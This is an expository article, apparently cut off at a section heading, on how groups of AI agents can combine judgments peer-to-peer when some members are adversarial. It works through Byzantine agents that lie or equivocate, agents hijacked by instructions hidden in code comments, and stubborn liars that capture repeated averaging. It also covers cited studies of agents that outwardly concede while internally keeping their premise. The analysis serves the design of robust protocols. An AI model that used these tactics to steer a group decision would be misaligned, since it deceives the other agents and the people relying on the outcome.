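# Peer-to-peer aggregation of judgments among AI agents when some participants are adversarial

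## The problem: combining judgments without a trusted centre

Peer-to-peer aggregation lets a group of agents combine their judgments into one without handing them all to a single party. Each agent sends its judgment to its neighbours, receives theirs, revises its own, and repeats. Computer scientists worked on such procedures for decades for use with processors and sensors. The participants can now be AI agents, usually large language models (LLMs) with instructions and tools, and the judgment can be a probability, a score, a verdict, a ranking or a written answer. Combining these judgments is difficult because some participants may be lying.

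Suppose seven AI agents review a piece of code, and each estimates the probability that it is safe to run. Five report honestly, giving 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.72. The other two want the code rejected whatever its merits, and report 0. A central aggregator that averages all seven reports gets 0.47, which is lower than any honest estimate. If the rule is to run the code when the estimate is above 0.5, the two liars have reversed the decision. An aggregator that takes the median instead gets 0.62. A central aggregator can therefore handle a pair of crude liars reasonably well, as long as it is honest, it stays online, and every agent is willing to report to it.

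In a peer-to-peer exchange, there may be nobody who sees all seven numbers. Each agent adjusts its estimate based on what its neighbours send. The two liars can lie again in every round and tell different neighbours different things. This seems harder to defend than a system with a trusted centre, so using it needs some justification.

### Why do without a centre

Some of the reasons for doing without a centre are ordinary engineering ones. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) lists lower latency, less communication and greater robustness when machines or links fail. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review, points out that an orchestrator, the agent that hands out work to other agents, becomes a bottleneck under heavy load and brings down the whole system if it fails.

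A centre is also the obvious thing to attack. Someone who corrupts the aggregator can make it output any number without corrupting any of the seven reviewers. Rotating the central role helps less than one might hope. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) examines systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. When several bad leaders follow one another, each failed vote requires another round of slow model calls. A leader with no bad intent can also do harm. In the paper's illustration, a leader's mediocre answer passes with four votes out of seven, although better answers were available.

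The reason most specific to AI agents is that they increasingly belong to different people. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that there is no natural central point of control when different parties build agents on different models and for different objectives. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) adds that such agents have no ready-made shared system for identity, reputation or audit, and according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an organisation has only a limited view of how another organisation's agents work internally. If the seven code reviewers belonged to seven companies, six would have to accept the seventh's aggregator, or all seven would have to find an outsider they trust. Sometimes such an outsider exists, which makes the case for peer exchange much weaker.

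It is hard to say how common such mixed groups will be. *Internet of Agents* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which traffic controllers, public-safety drones, driverless cars and rescue robots with different owners form a team for one emergency and then disband. It lists tolerance of Byzantine members as one requirement for such networks. Its own design is a hybrid, with gateway agents that register members and relay messages between domains. The Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard, already lets agents from different vendors find each other, delegate tasks and exchange results, but *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) puts its use at only 5 of 22 AI firms.

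### Networks, rounds and prompts

A network is a set of agents and the links along which they can send messages. Two agents joined by a link are neighbours. In a complete network every pair of agents is linked, and in a ring each agent has two neighbours. Links can also run one way, so that one agent receives another's messages but cannot reply directly.

Time runs in rounds. In each round every agent sends its current value to its neighbours, receives their values and computes a new one. In slightly adapted notation, LeBlanc and colleagues write the step as

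x_i(t+1) = f_i( x_j→i(t), for every j among i and its neighbours )

Here x_i(t) is agent i's value at round t, x_j→i(t) is the value agent j sent to agent i in that round, and f_i is agent i's update rule. The notation includes the recipient because a dishonest j may send different values to different agents. In a gossip protocol, agents exchange values only with neighbours, in pairs or small groups, over many rounds. In the classic version, each agent picks one neighbour at random each time.

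For a temperature sensor, f_i is a line of arithmetic, but for a language-model agent it is mostly a prompt. The software that runs the agent puts the task, the agent's last answer and its peers' latest messages into the model's input, and the model writes a revised answer. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), agents had to settle on one whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent received a short summary of earlier proposals, its own current number and its private notes, and returned a new number with a few sentences of public reasoning. In response to a second prompt, each agent then voted on whether to stop, and the game ended when two-thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) used a simpler version in which agents saw only the previous round's numbers, without any reasoning.

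The problem changes when agents follow a prompt instead of computing an arithmetic update rule. Their messages can carry arguments as well as numbers, and a liar can manipulate both. Even an honest agent may fail to carry out the protocol. Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games with no adversary, and only 41.6% ended with every agent agreeing on a number that one of them had started with. In most of the failures, the group ran out of time. Both models tested were small, and the larger one did far better (67.4% against 15.8%), so the overall rate may be a poor guide to the strongest current systems. Still, proving that an update rule converges does not establish that a model instructed to converge will do so.

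### Honest, Byzantine and stubborn agents

An honest agent follows the protocol, whether or not its judgment is good. A Byzantine agent may do anything, including lie, fall silent or collude with others. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around a city must agree on a plan of action by messenger, though some of them are traitors.

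Traitors are hard to handle because they can equivocate, which means sending different values to different neighbours in the same round. Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants. The first lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant reports that the commander's order was "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. Lamport and colleagues showed that, with ordinary unsigned messages, no procedure works for three generals if one is a traitor. More than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal, so tolerating F traitors takes at least 3F + 1 generals. Seven agents, for example, is the minimum for tolerating two liars. Unforgeable signatures remove this restriction because one lieutenant can show the other the order that the commander signed.

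In the code review, a Byzantine agent could equivocate by sending 0 to the agent at 0.60 and 1 to the agent at 0.72, which would push their judgments further apart. Equivocation doesn't work against a single central aggregator, since there is only one recipient. Some papers also consider adversaries that cannot equivocate. LeBlanc and colleagues use "malicious", as distinct from "Byzantine", for an agent that breaks the update rule but sends everyone the same value. The "Byzantine" agents of Berdoz and colleagues cannot equivocate, forge identities or suppress messages, so results about "Byzantine" agents do not always assume the same kind of adversary.

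A stubborn agent influences others but revises its own opinion little or not at all. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) applies the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion change to language models. The model represents stubbornness with a number λ between 0, where an agent keeps its initial opinion, and 1, where it moves freely toward its neighbours' opinions. Without deceiving anyone, the two agents whose opinion is 0 could repeat it to everyone in every round and still be a problem for a group that keeps averaging.

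No protocol can guarantee anything if every member may be Byzantine, so guarantees assume an upper limit, F. Under the F-total assumption, there are at most F Byzantine agents in the whole network. Under the F-local assumption, there are at most F among the neighbours of any one honest agent. If the seven reviewers sit in a ring with the two Byzantine agents in positions 1 and 4, no honest agent has both as neighbours, so the ring meets the 1-local limit. If the second Byzantine agent is in position 3 instead, the ring fails the limit because both neighbours of the agent in position 2 are Byzantine. The local limit puts no useful cap on the total. A ring with five Byzantine agents in a row is also 1-local, because the two honest agents are side by side and each has only one Byzantine neighbour.

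The designer assumes a value for F, which nobody measures. F makes sense only if each apparent member is a separate party, and Sybil identities (many apparent members under one controller) would undermine that condition.

### Different ways of being a bad member

A report of 0 can come from very different agents:

- a mistaken one, normally reliable, that misread a function this time;
- a weak one, perhaps a small model that cannot follow the code and guesses;
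- a misaligned one, whose training left it with an aim other than the one its owner intended;
- a hijacked one, sound in itself but now under an outsider's control, for instance through instructions hidden in the code's comments;
- a strategic one, which works out what report will move the others furthest and adapts as they respond.

The first two are honest in the sense above, and the others need not be. Receivers generally cannot tell which kind they are dealing with, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) classes both weak and adversarial agents as "Byzantine". One of its test groups has four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary. On mathematics problems, the strong models began at roughly 80% accuracy and the weak ones at roughly 25%. The protocol treats the two weak models and the adversary as potential threats (F = 3). Confusingly,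 the paper also calls the weak agents "honest", meaning non-adversarial.

Planning for the worst case covers every item on the list, but it discards information about how the agents differ. Good neighbours may correct a mistaken agent, and Lee and colleagues describe such agents as only temporarily Byzantine. A strategic agent has no interest in being corrected. A hijacked agent's good past record is no guide to what it will send now. Lamport and colleagues considered this case, using the example of a working processor operated by a human saboteur. They distinguished it from random malfunction because a saboteur will try to forge signatures, and preventing that requires cryptography.

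### Agreement, validity and accuracy

A group can succeed or fail in three respects, which the literature does not always distinguish. Agreement means all honest agents end with the same judgment. Validity means the result comes from honest inputs. Accuracy means the result is true.

Agents can all report the same answer without all being persuaded of it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) describes an experiment in which scripted peers unanimously asserted a wrong answer. The researchers examined the internal activity of agents that gave in and, in a fair share of cases, still found the premise behind the agent's original answer.

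For single numbers, the usual standard of validity, used by LeBlanc and colleagues, is that the final value must lie between the lowest and highest values that honest agents held at the start. In the code review, that interval runs from 0.60 to 0.72. It is called the convex hull of the honest opinions, and filters that discard extreme reports before averaging are meant to keep the group inside it. Berdoz and colleagues instead require the final value to be one that some honest agent started with. If the five honest reviewers all finish at 0.66, the result meets the interval standard but fails this one. Anand and Pappas use "valid consensus" to mean agreement alone, so five honest agents who all ended up at 0 would have reached one.

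None of these standards requires the agreed estimate to be accurate. Suppose the code contains a backdoor in a library that none of the honest reviewers opened. They exchange estimates, settle on 0.65 and run the code. They agree, and 0.65 is within the honest range, but the code is not safe. The two Byzantine agents were closer to the truth, though for bad reasons, and a protocol working as designed would have excluded them. Lamport and colleagues acknowledged that their own solution can make all processors use the same input, even if that input is meaningless. Berdoz and colleagues and Anand and Pappas deliberately set accuracy aside in their number games, which have no right number to find.

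Groups of language models fairly often agree on wrong answers to questions that have a right one, even without an adversary. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three different models discussed multiple-choice questions over four rounds, and 23.9% of the questions they initially disagreed on ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. That figure alone does not show that discussion caused the errors, because the models might have reached the same wrong answers by reconsidering alone. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that read each other's answers with agents that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Reading peers' answers raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

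How agents are told to regard one another can matter even more. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), making the stated relations between agents more positive raised the rate of wrong consensus on initially disputed questions from 11.2% to 32.0%. The share of cases in which a wrong two-to-one majority switched to the right answer barely changed, from 4.4% to 4.8%.

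## Repeated averaging, and how a stubborn member captures it

The simplest way for an agent to use its neighbours' judgments is to average them with its own, adopt the result, and repeat this each round. The statistician Morris DeGroot analysed this rule in 1974, and it is now a standard model in economics, sociology and computer science. The same algebra explains why honest groups can do well with the rule and why a single member that never revises its opinion can pull the whole group to that opinion.

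### The DeGroot model

Let x(t) be the list of all the agents' opinions at round t. Let W be a table of weights, in which W_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's opinion. Each row of W adds up to 1. One round of averaging is then

x(t+1) = W x(t)

and after t rounds the opinions are W^t x(0). The weights stay fixed. An agent that has heard a neighbour repeat itself for twenty rounds treats the twenty-first message just like the first.

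*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) gives conditions under which this process ends in agreement. The network should be strongly connected, meaning that every agent's opinion can reach every other agent, directly or through intermediaries. While opinions differ, some agent with the lowest opinion must then be listening to someone with a higher one, and some agent with the highest opinion to someone with a lower one, so the range tends to close. The exception is a network in which opinions only circulate, as when two agents each adopt the other's opinion outright and swap opinions forever. Aperiodicity rules out such cases by requiring that the lengths of the network's loops have no common divisor above 1. A strongly connected network meets this requirement if at least one agent gives some weight to its own current opinion.

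When opinions do converge, every agent ends at the same weighted average of the starting opinions:

consensus = s_1 x_1(0) + s_2 x_2(0) + … + s_n x_n(0)

The weight s_i is agent i's influence, and the influences add up to 1. To find them, suppose that the process had started from the opinions at round 1 instead of those at round 0. It would have ended in the same place. So the weights s must give the same total whether one applies them to x(0) or to W x(0), for any starting opinions at all. This is possible only if

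s = s W

and a list of weights with this property is a left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1. For a single agent the equation reads s_j = Σ_i s_i W_ij. An agent's influence is the attention it gets, with each agent's attention counted in proportion to that agent's own influence. Google's PageRank, which scores web pages by the links they receive, uses a closely related measure.

Golub and Jackson give an example with three agents. Agent A gives half its weight to B and half to C, B adopts A's opinion, and C adopts B's. Solving s = s W gives influences of 2/5 for A, 2/5 for B and 1/5 for C. Suppose they start at 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30:

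| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Limit | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The limit is 2/5 × 0.90 + 2/5 × 0.60 + 1/5 × 0.30 = 0.66, while the plain average of the three opinions is 0.60. Although nobody lied, the group ended up too high because only one agent gave any weight to C, the agent with the low estimate, and that weight was only one half. If C copied A instead of B, the opinions would never settle, and A would alternate between 0.45 and 0.90.

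If all links run both ways and each agent weights its neighbours equally, an agent's influence is proportional to its number of links. Suppose seven agents form a star, with one hub linked to six others, and every agent also counts itself as a neighbour. The hub has seven links and each outer agent has two, so the hub's influence is 7/19, or about 37%, and each outer agent's is 2/19, or about 11%. The hub's influence depends only on its position, not on how much it knows.

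### Gossip in pairs

There is a way to give every agent exactly equal influence on any connected network, without anyone knowing what the network looks like. Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues (2006), in *Randomized Gossip Algorithms*, analysed it for sensors that need to average out the noise in their temperature readings. It works as follows:

1. Each agent has a clock that ticks at random times, independently of the others.
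2. When agent i's clock ticks, i contacts one neighbour j, which it picks with probability P_ij.
3. The two agents exchange values, and both adopt the midpoint, (x_i + x_j)/2.
4. All the other agents keep their values until a tick involves them.

The midpoint rule preserves the group's average because two agents at a and b both move to (a + b)/2, which leaves their total unchanged. The five honest code reviewers start at 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.72, with a mean of 0.658. If the agent at 0.60 meets the one at 0.72, both move to 0.66. If one of those two then meets the agent at 0.62, both move to 0.64. The five values are now 0.64, 0.64, 0.65, 0.66 and 0.70, and their mean is still 0.658. Meetings never change the mean and can only shrink the spread, so the agents close in on the true average. In matrix terms, the columns of W add up to 1 as well as the rows, so every agent has an influence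 of 1/n.

This depends on both agents updating their values. If one keeps its old value, the total changes, and later meetings among the others do not restore it.

How long agreement takes depends on the network. Because each meeting is random, the analysis uses the average of all the possible one-meeting matrices. The largest eigenvalue of this average matrix is 1 and corresponds to full agreement, which further averaging does not change. The second-largest, λ₂, corresponds to the pattern of disagreement that fades most slowly. Each meeting multiplies the expected squared disagreement by at most λ₂. The difference 1 − λ₂ is the spectral gap, and a larger gap means faster agreement.

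Dimakis, Kar and colleagues (2010), in *Gossip Algorithms for Distributed Signal Processing*, give the result in a convenient form. Let T(ε) be the number of meetings after which the error is below a fraction ε of the size of the starting values, with probability at least 1 − ε, for the least favourable starting values. Then

T(ε) ≤ 3 ln(1/ε) / (1 − λ₂)

and there is a lower bound of the same order, so the gap really does set the speed. For seven agents who choose partners uniformly from the other six, the gap is 1/6. With ε = 0.01, the bound comes to 83 meetings. In a ring of seven, where each agent can contact only two others, the gap is about 0.054 and the bound rises to 257.

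The differences are much greater in larger networks. In a complete network of n agents, gossip needs roughly n messages, up to a constant factor. On a grid the number grows in proportion to n², because each piece of information in effect moves at random and takes about d² steps to cover a distance of d. Dimakis and colleagues point out that this is no better than having every agent send its value to every other. Adding up the values along a tree of links and sending back the result takes only about n messages. They consider n² a lot of messages to send in exchange for fault tolerance. The burden would be greater still for language-model agents if every exchange required a model call.

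The spectral gap can also be expressed using the network's Laplacian, a form that will come up again in connection with adversaries. For a network with weighted links, the Laplacian is the matrix with each agent's total link weight on the diagonal and minus the weight of each link elsewhere. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, the algebraic connectivity, measures how well connected the network is. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) notes that the spectral gap is exactly half the algebraic connectivity when each link's weight is the probability that it is the next one used. A network of two tight clusters with one link between them has low algebraic connectivity, and its agents are slow to agree. Agents can reach agreement faster by contacting some neighbours more often than others. Boyd and colleagues show how to compute the best contact probabilities and how agents can approximate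 them using only local messages.

### When averaging finds the truth

Golub and Jackson mainly ask whether the value that agents agree on is correct. They assume that each agent starts with an opinion equal to the true value plus an independent error that averages zero. They prove that, as the group grows, the consensus converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero.

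The proof starts from the error in the consensus, which is the sum of the individual errors, each multiplied by the agent's influence s_i. The variance of the consensus is therefore the sum, over all agents, of s_i² times the variance of agent i's error. Since the influences add up to 1, the sum of the s_i² cannot exceed the largest s_i, so if the largest influence goes to zero, the variance of the consensus does too. If some agent instead keeps an influence of at least c however large the group becomes, the variance stays above c² times the variance of that agent's error.

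This is encouraging for simple agents, which don't need to know the network, remember who said what, or reason about where their neighbours' opinions came from. But undue influence can be hard to spot. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, a leader gives a small weight δ to its followers as a whole, and each follower gives a small weight to the leader and the rest to itself. If both weights are 0.1, the leader's influence is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1), or one half, whether it has a thousand followers or a million. Its influence is this large, even though each follower gives it little weight, because it gives equally little weight to all the followers combined.

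In another example the agents stand in a line. Each gives 90% of its weight to the agent in front and 10% to the agent behind, and the agent at the head of the line gives the 90% to itself. Only one other agent listens to the head directly, but in a long line the head's influence is about 89%, so counting an agent's direct listeners can badly underestimate its influence.

Golub and Jackson give two conditions that together prevent such cases. No small group may receive vastly more weight from the rest of the network than it gives back, and no small group may give weight to only a tiny part of the network. They acknowledge that both conditions are hard to check on a given network.

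The theorem also holds only if the errors are independent and average zero, so it gives no guarantee against a backdoor that every reviewer missed.

Quick agreement is no sign that the theorem's condition holds. Golub and Jackson show this with four cases:

| | Accurate in a large group | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast agreement | Every agent weights all agents equally | Every agent gives all its weight to one agent |
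| Slow agreement | Every agent keeps nearly all its weight on itself and spreads the rest evenly | Every agent keeps nearly all its weight on itself and gives the rest to one agent |

Speed and accuracy depend on different properties of W. The time to agreement is roughly proportional to −1/log|λ₂|, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of W in absolute value. Accuracy depends on the agents' influences, which form the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue. An operator who sees the agents agree within two rounds therefore learns something about λ₂ but can't tell from this whether one agent dictated the answer.

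### Counting the same evidence twice

A single round of averaging can be rational. If each agent's opinion contains independent, normally distributed noise, the best estimate is an average that weights each opinion by its precision. By the second round, however, each neighbour's opinion already includes other agents' opinions, including the agent's own. An agent that keeps averaging treats this repeated information as new evidence. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure persuasion bias.

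Three agents in a line are enough to show the effect. Agent B talks to A and C, who don't talk to each other, and each agent averages itself and its neighbours with equal weights. Call their starting opinions a, b and c, and suppose that all three are equally reliable. After the first round, B holds (a + b + c)/3, which is the best estimate anyone could form. A holds (a + b)/2 and C holds (b + c)/2. In the second round B averages these three values and arrives at

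(5a + 8b + 5c)/18

B's starting opinion has come back through both neighbours and now makes up 44% of B's view, up from 33%. B had the right answer and then moved away from it. In the limit, all three agents weight b at 3/7 and both a and c at 2/7.

DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that an agent's influence depends on how well connected it is as well as on how accurate it is. As Golub and Jackson describe that work, a fixed group of agents that average in this way makes the best use of its information only if the weights happen to satisfy a very exact condition. Golub and Jackson's own theorem requires only that the distortion fade as the group grows. They also cite experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv on people in three-person networks, who did fairly well in some circumstances, but they too struggled to judge repeated observations and second-hand information.

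Pairwise gossip avoids the worst of this problem. If two agents meet twice in a row, the second meeting changes nothing because both already hold the midpoint. Each exchange also preserves the total of all opinions, so each starting opinion ends up with a weight of 1/n. A stubborn agent still benefits from repetition under either scheme, because its neighbours count the same unsupported opinion again each time they hear it.

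### Human groups

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that social influence improved group estimates in decentralized networks and undermined accuracy in centralized ones. Earlier research on the wisdom of crowds had held that people should estimate independently, because discussion makes their errors alike. The researchers randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, a centralized network or a control condition, and randomly assigned positions within each network. Participants estimated numerical quantities, such as the calories in a food. The researchers then compared each person's and each group's first answers with those given after social influence.

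The DeGroot model would predict the harm from centralization. The improvement is more surprising, because when everyone has equal influence, averaging brings opinions together without moving the group's mean. The mean would improve if people nearer the truth revised less, since keeping more weight on their own opinions would give them more influence over the group. A liar could gain the same influence by acting as firmly as someone who knows the answer.

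Later work found that decentralized groups are more accurate only on some tasks. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments in which 2,885 people in 99 groups worked on 54 estimation tasks. It classified each task by whether a normal or a log-normal distribution (one with a long tail of very high guesses) better fit people's first estimates. Decentralized groups had smaller errors on the normal tasks, but centralized groups did better on the log-normal ones, which were the majority. A few very high guesses can pull a plain average far from the truth, and when one person has most of the influence, that person is usually not someone who made such a guess.

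The word "usually" matters here because in their model every member is equally likely to occupy the centre, whereas an adversary would seek it deliberately. The argument is also weaker for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, than for guesses about calories or costs, which have no upper limit. But the plain average is still a poor summary when some reports are wildly off, even if nobody is lying.

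### One stubborn liar is enough

Of the seven code reviewers in the earlier example, five are honest, with a mean report of 0.658, and two always report 0. If the network is complete and each honest agent gives every agent, itself included, a weight of 1/7, each honest agent computes 5 × 0.658/7 = 0.47 in the first round. A central aggregator that took the plain average would also get 0.47, but it would stop there. The peer exchange continues to a second round, in which the five honest agents report 0.47, the two liars report 0 again, and the average falls to 5 × 0.47/7 = 0.34.

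| Round | Honest agents' mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.470 |
| 2 | 0.336 |
| 3 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.171 |
| 5 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.023 |

Each round multiplies the honest agents' opinion by 5/7, so it tends to zero. More generally, if k of n agents always report the same value z, which they can choose freely, each round multiplies the distance between the honest agents' mean and z by (n − k)/n. Two liars among seven control two-sevenths of a central average, but they eventually control the whole result of repeated averaging, because they repeat their report every round while the honest agents' original evidence enters only once.

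The eigenvector gives the same answer. A stubborn agent gives a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to everyone else, so no one influences it and the network is no longer strongly connected. With one stubborn agent whose opinion reaches everyone, the only solution of s = s W gives that agent an influence of 1 and everyone else an influence of 0. The size of the group affects only how long it takes to converge. With one liar among a thousand agents with equal weights, the distance between the honest agents' opinion and the liar's takes about 693 rounds to halve, but it eventually shrinks to zero. The breakdown point of a method is the fraction of Byzantine members beyond which it guarantees nothing, and plain repeated averaging has a breakdown point of zero.

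The liars don't need to send different values to different agents, collude, forge anything or know the shape of the network. An honest agent would do the same damage if a software fault made it resend its first answer forever. The honest agents also get no warning from disagreement among themselves. In the complete network, they all hold the same value from the first round onwards, even as that value falls.

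If stubborn agents disagree with one another, the group never reaches consensus. Suppose one of the two liars always reports 0 and the other always reports 1. The honest agents converge to the value x that satisfies x = (5x + 0 + 1)/7, which is 0.5. They would reach 0.5 whether they had started at 0.1 or 0.9, because the result depends only on the two liars' reports.

Pairwise gossip fails in the same way, since it preserves the total only when both partners move. If the seven agents meet in random pairs, a given honest agent meets one of the liars in 2 of the 21 possible pairings, and each such meeting halves its value. Each meeting in the group therefore multiplies the honest agents' expected mean by 20/21. After six meetings the expected mean is 0.49, below the threshold for running the code. After 83 meetings, the bound for reaching agreement if all seven were honest, it is about 0.01.

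Stopping early limits the damage. In a complete network, one round is enough to pool all the honest opinions, and later rounds only help the liars. Stopping after one round does not work in a sparse network, because evidence needs many rounds to cross it and a stubborn agent speaks in every one. Agents can also keep a permanent weight on their own starting opinions, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. If each honest reviewer gave its own first estimate half the weight in every new opinion, the honest mean would settle at 0.51 instead of 0, although the five would never fully agree.

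### Forceful agents that listen a little

Perfect stubbornness is an extreme case. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2010), in *Spread of (mis)information in social networks*, study what they call forceful agents, which influence others far more than others influence them. When agent i meets agent j in their model, one of three things happens:

- with probability β_ij, both adopt the midpoint, as in ordinary gossip;
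- with probability α_ij, j influences i, which moves to εx_i + (1 − ε)x_j, while j stays where it was;
- with the remaining probability, neither moves.

The number ε lies between 0 and 1/2. At 1/2, agent i believes it is in a normal exchange and fails to notice that j hasn't moved. Smaller values describe an especially persuasive j, such as a news outlet.

The key assumption is that even a forceful agent sometimes takes in a neighbour's opinion. Acemoglu and colleagues summarise it as "no man is an island". Given this and a connected network, all agents reach a consensus with certainty. The value they reach is partly a matter of luck, because it depends on who happens to meet whom and in what order, but its expected value is again a weighted average of the starting opinions. Write π_i for agent i's weight in that average, so that π_i − 1/n is its excess influence. The main bound is

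‖π − 1/n‖ ≤ (1/(1 − λ₂)) × (Σ p_ij α_ij)/n

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared excess influences. On the right, the first factor is 1 divided by the spectral gap of the underlying network of meetings. The second factor measures forceful influence per agent, with p_ij being the probability that i picks j to meet. For a given amount of forceful influence, the bound is tighter in a well-connected network. A forceful agent there hears from agents who have been listening to the whole group, which moderates its opinion before that opinion has spread far. In a network of loosely connected clusters, a forceful agent mostly hears its own opinion back from agents it has already persuaded. The worst outcomes arise when several forceful agents listen only to those they have influenced.

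In a large group, an agent that listens even slightly to the others has far less influence than one that ignores them. Suppose that in a complete network of n agents, all but one give every agent equal weight, while the exception gives a total weight of δ to the others and keeps the rest for itself. Solving s = s W gives the exception an influence of 1/(1 + nδ). With δ = 0.05, that is 74% in a group of seven and only 2% in a group of a thousand. With δ = 0, it is 100% in both. In the code review, if the two liars each gave the honest agents 5% of their weight, the group would settle at 0.098 instead of 0. In a group this small, that is not enough for the code to pass.

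The position of the forceful link in the network also affects how much influence each agent has. Acemoglu and colleagues consider six agents in two clusters of three, joined by a single link. One forceful agent dominates half of its meetings with one particular neighbour. An equal share of influence would be 17%. When the forceful link is the bridge between the clusters, each of the three agents on the forceful agent's side has an expected influence of 21%, and each agent on the other side has 12.5%. The forceful agent's two companions gain as much influence as it does because it passes their opinions to the other cluster. When the forceful link lies inside a cluster, the forceful agent has roughly 20% and the neighbour it dominates has roughly 14%, while the other four agents keep an equal share.

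These results have serious limits as protection against an adversary. The bound is not very informative for small groups. If seven agents meet at random and two of them dominate every honest agent that approaches them, the right-hand side is at least 1.43, while the left-hand side can never exceed 0.93. The benchmark also favors liars, since Acemoglu and colleagues define the truth as the average of everyone's starting opinions, including those of the forceful agents. For the seven reviewers this "truth" would be 0.47, which already counts the liars' opinions equally with everyone else's. The results also assume that everyone listens occasionally, which is reasonable for pundits and politicians, but a hijacked agent can refuse to listen without penalty. Acemoglu and colleagues exclude societies in which several forceful agents never change their minds, and note that opinions there would never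 settle.

### Networks that resist manipulation

Stubborn agents can also help a group reach the truth. *When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?*, by Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius, studies a network in which some agents know the truth and never change their beliefs. The paper calls these agents "stubborn", but "informed" is clearer here. The other agents keep receiving news about a question with two possible answers. In every round, each of them mixes the belief that its own news supports with its neighbours' beliefs. An outside manipulator can pay to send false news to any agents it chooses, and they cannot tell it from real news. There is enough false news to mislead an agent who relies on its own news alone.

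An agent is manipulated if it acts on the false answer when it would have acted on the true one without interference. It acts on the false answer once the probability it assigns to that answer exceeds (1 − b)/2, where b ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how much the payoffs favor acting on the false answer. If b = 0, the agent acts on whichever answer it thinks more likely, and if b = 0.5, it acts on the false answer once it thinks that answer has more than a 25% chance of being true.

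A complete network needs remarkably few informed agents. Suppose there are m of them among n, and every other agent divides its weight equally between its own news and the n agents' beliefs. If the manipulator feeds false news to all the uninformed agents, their common belief d in the false answer satisfies

d = (1 + (n − m)d)/(n + 1)

and therefore d = 1/(m + 1). The network is safe if this is no higher than the threshold, which means that

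m ≥ (1 + b)/(1 − b)

One informed agent is enough at b = 0, three at b = 0.5 and nine at b = 0.8, whether the network has twenty members or twenty thousand, and wherever the informed agents are in it. Mostagir and colleagues prove a similar result for dense networks in general, where a fixed number of informed agents is enough and that number depends on how dense the network is.

Sparse networks are much harder to protect. In a ring where each agent gives half its weight to its own news and half to the agent before it, an uninformed agent next to an informed one has a 50% belief in the false answer, the next agent has 75%, and the one after that has 88%. At b = 0, half of all the agents must be informed, and they must alternate with the uninformed ones. A block of informed agents sitting together protects the ring no better than one informed agent would. For networks in which all positions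 are alike and each agent has k neighbours, the sufficient condition is

φ k m/(n − m) ≥ (1 + b)/(1 − b)

where φ is the share of the links to informed agents that come from uninformed ones. The informed agents must also be placed symmetrically. If b = 0 and φ = 1, an agent with 20 neighbours is in a network that needs about one informed member in 21. Mostagir and colleagues also blend a ring gradually into a complete network and find a sharp transition: once the network is dense enough, the manipulator can no longer deceive anyone.

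Groups are easiest to manipulate when agents give intermediate weight to their own news, because they absorb false news and then pass it on. If they give it very little weight, the informed agents' knowledge eventually reaches everyone. If they give it nearly all their weight, the manipulator gains nothing from the network and must spend resources to reach each target separately. Making agents somewhat more sceptical of their news therefore does not always help, because it can move a group from the high extreme into the vulnerable intermediate range.

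These guarantees assume that the manipulator stays outside the network. It can deceive members but does not control any, and a deceived member still reports its belief honestly. Suppose instead that the group has a informed agents who always report v and l liars who always report 0, in a complete network with equal weights. The remaining agents settle at

a v/(a + l)

so the number of informed agents needed now grows with the number of liars. If the informed agents are at 0.9 and the group runs the code above 0.5, two informed agents against two liars bring the others to 0.45, and a third raises them to 0.54.

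## Discarding extreme reports before averaging

Repeated averaging fails because each agent uses every report it receives, however far that report is from the others. An agent can protect itself by sorting the reports, discarding a few from each end and averaging the rest. The number it should discard depends on F, the assumed maximum number of Byzantine agents, and no method can handle F above a certain limit.

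### Why more than two-thirds must be honest

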